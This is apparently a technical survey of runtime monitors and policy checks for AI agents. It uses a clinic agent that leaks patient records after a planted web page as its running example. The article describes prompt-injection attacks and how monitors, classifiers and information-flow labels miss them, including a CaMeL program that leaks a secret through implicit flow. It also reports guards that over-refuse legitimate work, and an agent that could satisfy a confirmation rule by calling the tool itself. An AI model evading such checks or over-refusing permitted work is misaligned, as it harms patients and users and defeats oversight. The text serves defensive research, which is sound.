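Suppose the clinic adds a tool called `list_appointments`, which returns names, times and the reason for each visit. At first the gateway blocks it, because no `permit` mentions it. Someone adds the `permit` so that the receptionists can use the tool, but doesn't update the secrecy rule because nothing prompts them to look at it. The agent can now find out who is coming in for a cancer follow-up and email that to anyone.

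Refusal by default therefore protects the clinic from unknown tools, but not from tools it approved without checking what they reveal. The same problem arises with tools that send data, such as a calendar tool that emails invitations. The rule would also miss a reading at a second gateway, because the `eventResource` line matches only events at the gateway handling the email.

According to InfoQ, Dogwood generates its list of actions from the agent's tool manifest, with one action per tool. The clinic could have a short program compare that list with the rule and stop any deployment that includes an unclassified tool, but somebody still has to decide what each tool reveals. AgentCore also accepts only 25 temporal policies per policy engine, so a clinic that writes a separate `forbid` for every reading tool can cover at most 25 of them.

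### A tutorial with the rules reversed

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) walks through seven rules for an imaginary private bank whose agent trades on behalf of clients. In the copy hosted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, several of the printed rules don't do what the surrounding text says:

| Stated aim | What the printed rule does |
|---|---|
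| Trade only in a portfolio that the client lookup returned | Compares the profile number in the two calls and never looks at the portfolio |
| Stop once trades reach $60,000 in total | Adds up a cost field on price lookups instead of trades |
| Block trading after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor | Permits trading only after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor |

The last of these comes from writing `permit … unless` instead of `permit … when`, which would let the agent trade only when nobody was watching.

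Even if AWS corrected all three, a more general mistake would remain. The bank wants every trade to have a client lookup, a fresh price and a total below the cap, and large trades to have an approval as well. The tutorial writes each requirement as a separate `permit` for the same action, but one applicable `permit` is enough to allow a trade, so a trade only has to meet one of them. The approval rule permits any trade under $25,000 without checking the history. With all seven rules installed as printed, the agent could make a $15,000 trade without a client lookup or a price, even if the total exceeded the cap.

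Testing the approval rule alone would not reveal the error, which appears only when the rule is combined with others. The bank could fix this by putting all the conditions into one `permit`, or by writing each requirement as a `forbid` with an exception. AWS's guide to natural-language authoring follows the second convention, writing rules that grant something as `permit` and rules that limit something as `forbid`.

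The tutorial also includes what is needed to catch most of these errors. After each rule, it prints a small table of situations and expected decisions, and the reversed rule fails the first row of its own table. AgentCore has a `LOG_ONLY` mode in which the gateway records what it would have decided without blocking anything. Before relying on any of its rules, the clinic could load them all together and run its table of sequences in that mode.

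### What looking back costs

InfoQ reports that AWS acknowledges three drawbacks. The system has to store events, evaluation time can depend on the length of the log, and policies with temporal conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis.

For a clinic, storing the event history matters for privacy as much as for disk space. A `response` event includes the tool's output, so the history of `read_record` calls may contain patients' files. The clinic needs to decide who can see that history and when to delete it.

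A monitor can check the clinic's rule using only the time of the latest reading, so the rule does not inherently make evaluation slower. Sums and counts over a window require more information. AgentCore limits the slowdown by allowing each policy at most three temporal operators and each window at most 24 hours.

The serious problem is the loss of analysis. A program can compare two sets of Cedar policies mathematically and establish, for instance, whether a new version allows anything that the old one refused, without trying every request. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this kind of comparison as a reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, where temporal policies are still to come. Dogwood evaluates each temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request. Cedar then makes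 its decision without access to the sequence of events behind that fact. The AWS team said it built a separate language because adding history to Cedar would have meant losing this analysis. Authors therefore have the least help with temporal rules, which are the easiest to get wrong.

The version of Dogwood that AWS released in August came with an interpreter meant for testing, not production. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine, which it describes as "temporal governance for agent actions", and Strands Box, a sandbox that runs on Dogwood. Strands Box checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands, code or API calls (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). This extends ordering rules to an agent's work on a computer, where a single shell command can both read data and send it.

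In December 2026 AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that drafts policies and deploys them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, says it uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and find paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. It also shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block. Pogorelec doesn't say whether the reasoning covers temporal conditions. If it does, AWS has recovered some of what Dogwood gave up. Either way, replaying recorded calls would show the clinic that a new rule blocks ordinary letters to patients, but it wouldn't reveal that the rule misses an attack that hasn't happened yet.

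### From English to a formula

Most clinics already have their rules in a staff handbook, and would rather have software translate them than learn Dogwood. AWS offers an AI translator for this. It splits the document into individual requirements, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest, and runs each result through Dogwood's compiler. If the compiler rejects a rule, the translator uses the error messages to try again, up to a limited number of times.

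Setting rules aside early is sensible, because a forced translation could compile without errors but enforce a different rule. AWS's examples of rules that don't fit include an order to act in the customer's best financial interest, a ban on wire transfers on bank holidays, and a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions. A policy engine can only allow or refuse a call, so it also can't remove a Social Security number from a note before storing it. For the clinic, "take out the patient's name before you send it" would fail for the same reason.

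The rules that do fit are often vague in ways a human colleague wouldn't notice. In one AWS example, a bank caps transfers at $50,000 within any 12 hours. The wording leaves unclear whether failed attempts count, and the translator counted them, which is the cautious reading for a cap. "Send nothing outside after reading a patient's record" is vaguer, because it leaves out the time limit, the tools and the patient. AWS advises the clinic to supply these details, since the translator otherwise has to invent them.

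The compiler checks that the rule is well formed and that the tools and fields it names exist, but it can't check whether the translation is correct. A rule that wrongly used `unless` in place of `when` would pass. AWS says that validation doesn't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, and leaves that judgment to the document's owner. AWS doesn't report how often the translations are correct, so a clinic has no basis for skipping the review.

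People aren't especially good at the review either. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic, using three written surveys and a round of talk-aloud interviews over two years. They asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to judge whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Some participants thought that "a until b" could be true even if b never happened, which is the mistake that's easy to make with the clinic's precondition rule. Others left out an "always" that the English sentence had implied, so their formula constrained only the first moment of the trace.

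Participants made the most errors when translating English into a formula, which is what a rule's author has to do. They worked with the traditional symbols, so the study doesn't measure how often people would misread `formerly within` or an arrow between two tool calls. Plainer words might well help with "until", but they wouldn't have helped with the reversed rule in AWS's tutorial, which already uses only ordinary English words. A nurse who has never seen a formula can still tell from a row of the clinic's table whether that email should have been sent.

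## How does a monitor stop a forbidden step before it happens?

A monitor can prevent a violation only if it decides whether to allow a tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. *ScopeJudge* (2026) distinguishes this pre-execution check from a post-hoc check, in which the judge reads a finished run. A post-hoc check has more information but comes too late to stop the clinic's email.

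### The loop

Suppose the clinic's agent has read Adams's record and now wants to email a pharmacy.

1. The model writes a `send_email` call with an address and a message. The control program passes it to the monitor instead of the tool.
2. The monitor adds the call provisionally to the trace and works out which facts are true. Here `send` is true, and so is "O read".
3. It checks the extended trace against each rule. The secrecy rule fails.
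4. If every rule had held, the tool would have run and the monitor would have recorded its result. Since one failed, the monitor takes the call back out of the trace. It then blocks the call, replaces it with a safe one or asks a person.
5. The model receives either the tool's result or an explanation of the refusal, and proposes its next call.

These steps follow ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system. ContrAgent takes a refused call out of the trace, so a refused attempt to open a record doesn't switch on the email ban, because the agent saw nothing. AWS's documents left open whether a refused call counts in Dogwood. ContrAgent also checks a tool's result before the model sees it and can withhold it, but that doesn't undo anything the tool did.

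Most of the guards that developers ship keep much less history. According to Kekatos and colleagues, a typical rule in these guards inspects the pending call and at most one flag set earlier in the session. One flag is enough to enforce the plain secrecy rule, but not "open only the records that staff have approved", which requires the monitor to match the patient in the pending call to one in an earlier approval.

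People who are asked to approve an agent's steps can fall into the habit Meta warned about, approving requests without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so we can't infer from the 3% how many bad ones users approved. Still, a clinic would do better to ask its nurses a few important questions than to ask about every email.

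A monitor can also end the whole run, and Elkoussy and Perez compare this option with a warning. The three systems below let the agent continue after a refused call, and they differ mainly in how they guide it to an acceptable one.

### Checking the call while the model writes it

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, builds the check into the generation of the call. Its rule language offers a few templates. `Before` expresses a precondition. `Seq` means that one call happens and another follows it, so negating `Seq` forbids that order. In slightly simplified notation, the clinic's precondition and secrecy rules are:

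```
Before(read_record(patient = p), True,
       ask_approval(patient = q), p == q && output == "yes")

not Seq(read_record(patient = p), True,
        send_email(to = a), True)
```

A second negated `Seq` would cover `search_web`.

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and passes them to Z3, an existing solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The call passes the check if there is at least one way to continue the trace that obeys every rule. Once the agent has read a record, adding `send_email` fails the check, because every continuation would contain a read followed by an email.

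Agent-C handles duties differently. If the clinic requires a log entry after each reading, a trace without the entry can still be completed correctly, so the agent may continue. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If the log entry is still missing, no valid continuation exists, and the session ends in an error state. Agent-C can therefore report a neglected duty but can't make the agent perform it, and the proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally.

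How Agent-C recovers from a refused call depends on the model. If the developer has released the model's weights, Agent-C can work with the probabilities of each next token, so it backtracks. It discards the call back to the tool's name, penalises the choice that failed and lets the model write again. Commercial providers don't expose enough of these probabilities, so with Claude and GPT-5 it reprompts, discarding the call and sending the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent broke no rules with either method, but it completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with reprompting. Backtracking also used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens. If the retries run out, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error message, which the model sees at its next step.

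The main tests used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 tasks per domain in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table gives conformance without Agent-C.

| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 115 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary | 50 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
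| Retail, adversarial | 17 | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, adversarial | 17 | 47.1% | 78.4% |

With Agent-C, every figure in the table rises to 100%. Without it, average conformance across all tasks was 77.4% for Sonnet and 83.7% for GPT-5. Sonnet's average was low in large part because it followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks.

Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, according to the paper's summary. The results for the separate domains imply lower averages, rising from about 66% to 69% for Sonnet and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5. Part of the gain comes from the definition of utility, which counts a task only if the agent completes it and follows the policy. An unguarded agent therefore gets no credit for a task it finished by breaking a rule. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary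 task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### What 100% means

Agent-C should get a perfect score by design, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any call it lets through keeps the trace compliant with the written rules. In the algorithm as printed, a call goes through only if the solver returns a positive answer, so a timeout leads to a refusal. The experiment therefore tests whether the software matches the proof, and it can't show that the written rules match the shop's policy.

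The printed rule for the shop's refunds doesn't quite match the policy, which allows only a gift card already in the customer's account. The rule's formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and doesn't check whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as conforming.

Confirmations raise a similar problem. τ-bench has no tool for recording that a customer has said yes, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent one. The agent makes that call itself, so it could satisfy the rule even if the customer never confirmed. The clinic has less of this problem because a member of staff provides the answer from `ask_approval`.

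### The same checker for blocking and grading

ContrAgent, from September 2026, checks each call once it is complete, using an automaton like the clinic's three-state machine, and leaves the model's generation unchanged. Each rule is a contract that combines an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For the clinic, the assumption could be that the approval service identifies the staff member who replied, and the guarantee could be that the agent opens no record before receiving a yes. If something goes wrong, the report shows which part failed, so the clinic knows whether to investigate the approval service or the agent.

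The same automaton can also check a recorded run. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a safety rule whose assumption held, a finished run fails if and only if the violation had already become permanent at some earlier point in the run. A clinic could therefore test a new rule on last month's traces before using it to block any steps.

The live test ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures in seven customer-service domains, including healthcare. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action was blocked.

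| Condition | Success, all domains | Safety, all domains | Success, healthcare | Safety, healthcare | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | 90% | 48% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 52% | 95% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 20% | 100% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 83% | 100% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent and the second model both reached 98% safety, but the second model did so by refusing most legitimate work too. With a weaker Gemini model as the agent, ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98% while its success fell to 68%. That fits the design, since the agent's capability affects whether it finishes the task but not the monitor's verdict.

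The other three benchmarks used recorded runs. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, replaying GPT-4o's runs under ContrAgent's rules cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. The rules used the benchmark's list of legitimate targets, which a real clinic wouldn't have. On R-Judge, which asks whether a recorded run was unsafe, 97% of ContrAgent's alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the unsafe runs. Its combined score of 91.8% beat GPT-4o's 74.4% and a human baseline of about 89%. AgentAuditor, a system built on a language-model judge, scored higher than ContrAgent.

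On the fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule all four times. Almost all of this gap came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed correctly and within the rules rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

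ContrAgent's clearest advantage is speed. A check took a median of 0.16 milliseconds on AgentDojo and 0.59 milliseconds on τ²-bench, where it evaluated 43 contracts per call. Xiao and colleagues give figures of about 50 milliseconds for a small classifier and about 500 for a language-model filter.

ContrAgent's contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 replayed SOPBench runs that the benchmark counts as unsafe. In nearly all of the rest, the software read the facts correctly, but nobody had written a contract that the run broke. The paper's only direct test of a "never X after Y" rule is a single constructed trace in which an agent changes a file after a money-laundering check has frozen it. ContrAgent caught the change, while a guard that checks each call separately missed it.

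Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source software, so the company has an interest in these comparisons. The AgentDojo figures for rival defences come from published results rather than new runs.

### Telling the agent what to do next

ContrAgent's success in healthcare fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, even though it was allowed to. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of stalling was the most common failure among the other guards it tested. In one task, a user asks for a business-class flight that the travel manual doesn't allow, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec, a guard with fixed rules, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. In another task, DynaGuard's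 judging model misread the manual and refused 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups.

MENTOR, from October 2026, blocks a forbidden call and suggests one that would work. It treats the rules as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result. Each position records what the rules still require. Before the agent starts, software goes through each position and marks which calls would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring an unfinished duty closer to completion.

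Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's agent to send Adams an appointment reminder and to check the dose in his file. Under the plain secrecy rule, an agent that reads the file first can never send the reminder, but a monitor that enforces only this rule would still let the agent read the file and then block the email. If the reminder is also required, MENTOR blocks the agent from reading the file and directs it to send the email first. Agent-C's solver would also block the agent from reading the file, but its error message only lists possible reasons for the failure.

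MENTOR can give its advice as text, along with the part of the manual that the agent was about to break. With an open model, it can also change the token probabilities, setting those of forbidden calls to zero and raising those of useful ones. Text usually worked better. The main exception was the small Llama 3.1 model, which struggled to follow the text advice on one of the two main benchmarks and improved more there when MENTOR changed the probabilities.

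Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. On the healthcare tasks from SOPBench (which they call by its earlier name, AgentOrca), text advice raised Qwen3-8B's score from 23% to 92%, but the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's only from 87% to 92%. They also compared MENTOR with other guards on their own benchmark, MANTRA. In its Operations domain, Google's small Gemma 4 model scored 51% without a guard, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR's text advice. Some gains were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks. They left Agent-C out of the comparison and describe its code as unreleased, although Kamath and colleagues link to it.

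MENTOR's checker is deterministic, but some of its inputs come from a language model that turns the request and free-text results into facts. A nurse's reply of "fine, but only the medication page" has to become a yes, a no or something in between before any rule can use it. The choice of model for this job greatly affects the results. In one MANTRA domain, Qwen3-8B succeeded in three runs out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the facts, but on 7% or fewer when untuned open models did. With no guard, it had succeeded in five runs out of five on 33%, so a clinic that chose a poor model to supply the facts would be worse off than with no guard. The problem is fixable, since a small model trained for the job reached 68%.

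The duties aren't absolute either. MENTOR doesn't let the agent finish while a duty is unmet, but on MANTRA it stops after 25 calls.

### Estimating the risk in advance

A monitor with fixed rules acts only when the agent attempts a forbidden call. That is early enough to block an email, but too late to enforce a rule like "log every reading within ten minutes", because refusing a call doesn't keep the deadline from passing. For cases like this, *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the chance of a future violation and intervenes when it gets too high.

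ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state leads to another in recorded runs, and adds a small constant so that a possible step that doesn't appear in those runs doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from then on, and acts if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

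The clinic's secrecy rule can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that after the agent reads a record, each step has a 10% chance of being a forbidden email and a 30% chance of ending the session. Otherwise nothing changes. The chance of an eventual violation is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%, so the chance of staying safe is 75%. Suppose also that before the agent reads a record, each step has a 20% chance of being a reading and a 20% chance of ending the session. Half of all sessions then include a reading, and the chance of staying safe is 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 87.5%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor intervenes before the agent has done anything. With a threshold of 80%, it intervenes after the reading, and with 70% it never intervenes.

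The experiments show the same sensitivity. Without a monitor, a household agent in simulation acted unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the run at a threshold of 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but task completion fell to 10.4%. When it instead added a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. In simulated driving, where the driver wasn't a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30% and gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead. At 50%, it raised an alarm on three quarters of the safe runs, and at 70% on all of them.

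Neither experiment involved leaking data. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, but their analysis calls for at least 185 runs in driving and 530 in the household tasks to give the estimates a statistical guarantee. That guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant in the agent's history. A clinic that can block the email has little reason to accept this uncertainty for its secrecy rule, though it might accept it for a deadline.

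### A language model as the judge

When the agent has paraphrased Adams's test results in Baker's letter, a fixed rule can't recognise them, but a language model that reads the letter might, because it can interpret the meaning of a message. The model can also apply instructions that nobody has managed to write as a formula, such as "don't promise the patient anything the doctor hasn't agreed to".

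How well a judge model can stop a forbidden step depends first on what it can see. *ORBIT* (2026) includes a monitor that sends each call separately to a small model, GPT-5 Nano, and by default blocks any call that scores at least 0.5 for suspiciousness. Since the model sees no history, it can't tell an email sent before the agent reads sensitive data from the same email sent afterward.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges that read finished runs. He built a simulated support desk, generated 100 correct runs, and made 300 faulty ones by changing one step in each. In 50 of these, the agent issued a refund without first checking the customer's eligibility, the same kind of mistake as opening a record without approval. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to check every step caught all 50 and flagged none of the correct runs. Given only the request and the final reply,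 it flagged many faulty runs, but when the fault hadn't changed the reply, it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the full trace flagged all 100 correct runs.

A rule checker caught the 50 skipped checks as well. It missed every case in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, because no rule required reading the policy. The 14-billion-parameter judge caught all of those cases. Neither was good at catching promises the agent had invented. The judge caught 9 of 50, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence. So the judge found faults that the rules missed, but mostly not the kind that a judge able to interpret meaning seems best suited to find. These models are also far weaker than the best ones available now.

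The judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, barely more than half of the judge's alarms would be correct.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls before it runs and blocks the risky ones. gu-log (2026) reports the company's figures from March. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real calls. The full system reduced this to 0.4% but missed more of the calls it should have blocked. The miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. The clinic's secrecy rule would catch every attempt that used a listed tool after a listed reading, but it would also block every ordinary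 letter written after such a reading.

The two kinds of check can run together. Claude Code applies users' fixed permission rules before the classifier, except for some very broad rules that allow commands. A clinic could likewise apply its ordering rules first and have the judge read only the emails that they let through. The judge could then block more emails, but it could not release one that the secrecy rule had refused.

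## How does information-flow tracking enforce the same rule?

The clinic's secrecy rule blocks every email after a reading, even one unrelated to the patient. Information-flow tracking, a technique from the 1970s, tracks where the email's contents came from. Each piece of data carries a secrecy label, and software copies that label onto anything the data may have influenced. A monitor then checks an outgoing message's label against its recipients. The simplest version enforces the same ordering rule. Finer versions let some harmless emails through, but they require knowing which data influenced each email, which is hard to establish once a language model has processed the data.

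### Labels and the lattice

The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret". Text that draws on both public and secret data must count as secret, because it might reveal something secret. The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in 1976, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) briefly explains how it applies to agents.

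The labels form a lattice. Some labels are more restrictive than others, written public ⊑ secret, and any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. If a text z draws on x and y, its label is the join of theirs:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

A label can also combine confidentiality and integrity. At the clinic, a patient's record is trusted and secret, while a web page is untrusted and public. Neither label is more restrictive than the other, but their join, untrusted and secret, is more restrictive than both. A summary that draws on both the record and the page carries this joined label.

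A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. Adams's record might carry {clinic, Adams} and Baker's {clinic, Baker}. The join is the intersection of the two sets, so a letter that draws on both records carries {clinic}, and the monitor won't send it to either patient. This catches the letter to Baker with Adams's results pasted in by mistake, which the patient-specific temporal-logic formula allowed.

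### One label for the whole context

A language model receives its entire context each time it chooses a call, and the software around it can't tell which parts affected the choice. The cautious solution is to give the context one label and put that label on everything the model writes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a basic agent that works this way. Its context starts as trusted and public. Whenever a tool returns a result, the software updates the label of the context:

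context ← context ⊔ result

A monitor can apply two checks before each call. It allows a consequential action only if the context is trusted, and it allows information to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose the only confidentiality labels are public (0) and secret (1). The join becomes "or", so the context's label is 1 exactly when the agent has read something secret. This is the same bit a monitor stores to evaluate "O read". Refusing to send when the bit is 1 enforces G(send → not O read). Labels 0 and 1 are the *clean* and *triggered* states of the clinic's machine.

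With integrity added, one label enforces the secrecy rule and the integrity rule together. Here it is on the attack from the planted web page, with an approval step:

| Step | Call | Label of the result | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_web` | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| 2 | `ask_approval` | trusted, public | untrusted, public |
| 3 | `read_record` | trusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
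| 4 | `send_email` | the monitor refuses the call | untrusted, secret |

The email at step 4 fails both checks. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the action passes either check. With two-valued labels, this policy blocks outgoing data only after the agent has taken in both secret and untrusted data. Sinha and colleagues derived the same rule from the lethal trifecta. The approval at step 2 doesn't change the label, so a precondition rule such as "open no record without approval" still needs its own check.

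The label and the formula give different results for a single tool that both reads a record and sends it. Such a call violates the formula, but the monitor allows it because the tool hasn't returned anything yet, so the context's label is still public. The clinic would have to forbid the tool or give it a policy that accounts for the data it reads internally.

### What the ordering rule stops and what it blocks needlessly

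As long as the monitor recognises every call that returns a record's contents and every call that can send data out, the ordering rule keeps the agent's emails from depending on the records at all. This covers copied text, paraphrases and the Tuesday-or-Wednesday assistant, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

This protection covers only one session and only data that arrives through a tool. If a nurse types "Adams is HIV positive" into her request, the agent has patient data without having read a record. Costa and colleagues treat users' messages as public by default, so their label would also miss this data unless the clinic changed the default.

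The ordering rule also blocks emails that reveal nothing. Suppose a nurse asks the agent to look up Adams's dose, ask a pharmacy for its Saturday hours and send Adams his dose. An attacker then gets the agent to propose a fourth call. Adams's record carries the readers {clinic, Adams}, and the third column assumes that the software has the correct label for each message:

| Call | Ordering rule, or one two-valued label for the context | A reader label on each value |
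|---|---|---|
| `read_record`, Adams | allow | allow |
| `send_email` to the pharmacy, asking about hours | block | allow, because the question is public |
| `send_email` to Adams, with his dose | block | allow, because Adams may read it |
| `send_email` to the attacker, with the record | block | block |

Labeling individual values allows the two useful emails and still blocks the theft. But the question to the pharmacy counts as public only if the record did not influence it. If a model wrote the question after reading the record, it could have hidden Adams's diagnosis in the wording.

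### FIDES hides data behind variables

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids the need to measure that influence by keeping data out of the model's context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares its label with the context's label. If showing the result to the model would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model may see an email's date but not its body.

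The model can still use text that is hidden from it. It can call `send_email` with a variable's name as the message, and FIDES substitutes the real text and its label before the monitor checks the call. To extract the dose from Adams's record, the main model sends a question and the variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, whose label is the join of the labels of everything that went into it. This arrangement comes from the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

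Some tasks require the main model to see the data. If the nurse says "do whatever the doctor's note asks", the model can't choose its next call without reading the note. FIDES has an `inspect` tool for this, which reveals the variable and raises the context's label. From then on, the agent is under the same restrictions as one that read the note directly. The restrictions therefore start when the main model sees the record, rather than when the agent opens it.

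Instead of hiding the note or revealing it in full, the main model can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a short list. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry a working prompt injection, but it can still reveal whether a patient's test was positive. Costa and colleagues didn't use this option in their experiments.

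FIDES offers a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves from a secret source into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent has found two public leaflets, one on diabetes and one on asthma, and holds both in variables. It then reads Adams's record and emails one leaflet to an outsider. A policy that checks only the label of the message allows the email because the leaflet is public, but the choice of leaflet reveals the diagnosis. The ordering rule would block the email.

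Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. They argue that preventing leaks through choices as well would essentially mean banning any tool that may write public data after any tool that may read secret data. That ban is the ordering rule, which they consider too restrictive.

Their prompt injection experiments created variables only for untrusted data, not for secret data, so they did not test hiding patient records from the main model.

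### CaMeL fixes the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, has a model write the whole program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For the nurse's request, the plan might be:

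```
record = read_record("Adams")
dose = quarantined_model("Find the current dose", record)
send_email(pharmacy, "What are your Saturday hours?")
send_email(adams, dose)
```

An interpreter then runs the plan. It labels every value with *Sources*, which records where the value came from, and *Readers*, which lists who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. The question about Saturday hours comes from the plan, so it is public even though the interpreter has already opened the record.

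If an attacker has planted instructions in Adams's record, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return a different value for `dose`. It can't add a fifth line that emails the attacker. Adams could still receive the wrong dose, unless a policy blocks medical advice from an untrusted source.

A CaMeL plan can contain conditions and loops, but the privileged model has to write them in advance. Kolluri and colleagues identify this as the main difference from FIDES, whose model can inspect a result and then decide what to do next.

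The labels in CaMeL can also miss a leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give an example with a bank balance, which translates to the clinic like this:

```
positive = True
flag = True
if record.test_positive:
    flag = False
if flag:
    positive = False
if positive:
    send_email(outsider, "The test was positive")
```

If the test is positive, the first condition sets `flag` to false and makes it secret. The program then skips the line that would change `positive`, so `positive` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the test is negative, `flag` stays true and public, so the program sets `positive` to false and sends nothing. In both cases the last condition depends on `positive`, which is labeled public but matches the test result. CaMeL misses this because it raises a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to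 that variable, and the program skips the assignment to `positive` when the test is positive.

A planner that has seen only the nurse's request has little reason to write such a program, but the example shows that CaMeL's labels don't guarantee secrecy for every program CaMeL can run. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the ordinary Python loop that retries a failed plan. The loop runs outside the tracked interpreter, and whether a policy blocked the plan can depend on secret data, so an attacker who can make the loop repeat could learn a secret one bit at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python features such as exceptions make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and recommends a language designed for security.

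CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they can't directly express a rule about the whole session. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds such rules. It turns the plan into a state machine and uses an existing program, nuXmv, to check every path through it before any tool runs. The clinic's secrecy rule fits one of CaMeLoT's templates, "after a, b never occurs". The plan above would fail that rule because it reads the record before sending the emails. CaMeLoT would report the offending path to the privileged model, which could move the pharmacy email to the top of the plan. The model couldn't do the same with the email to Adams, because that email needs the dose.

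Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that handles computer-security alerts, such as "confirm which machine is affected before isolating it", and wrote one unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified CaMeL that tracked only taint rejected one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the difference was expected. None of the rules had the form "never X after Y".

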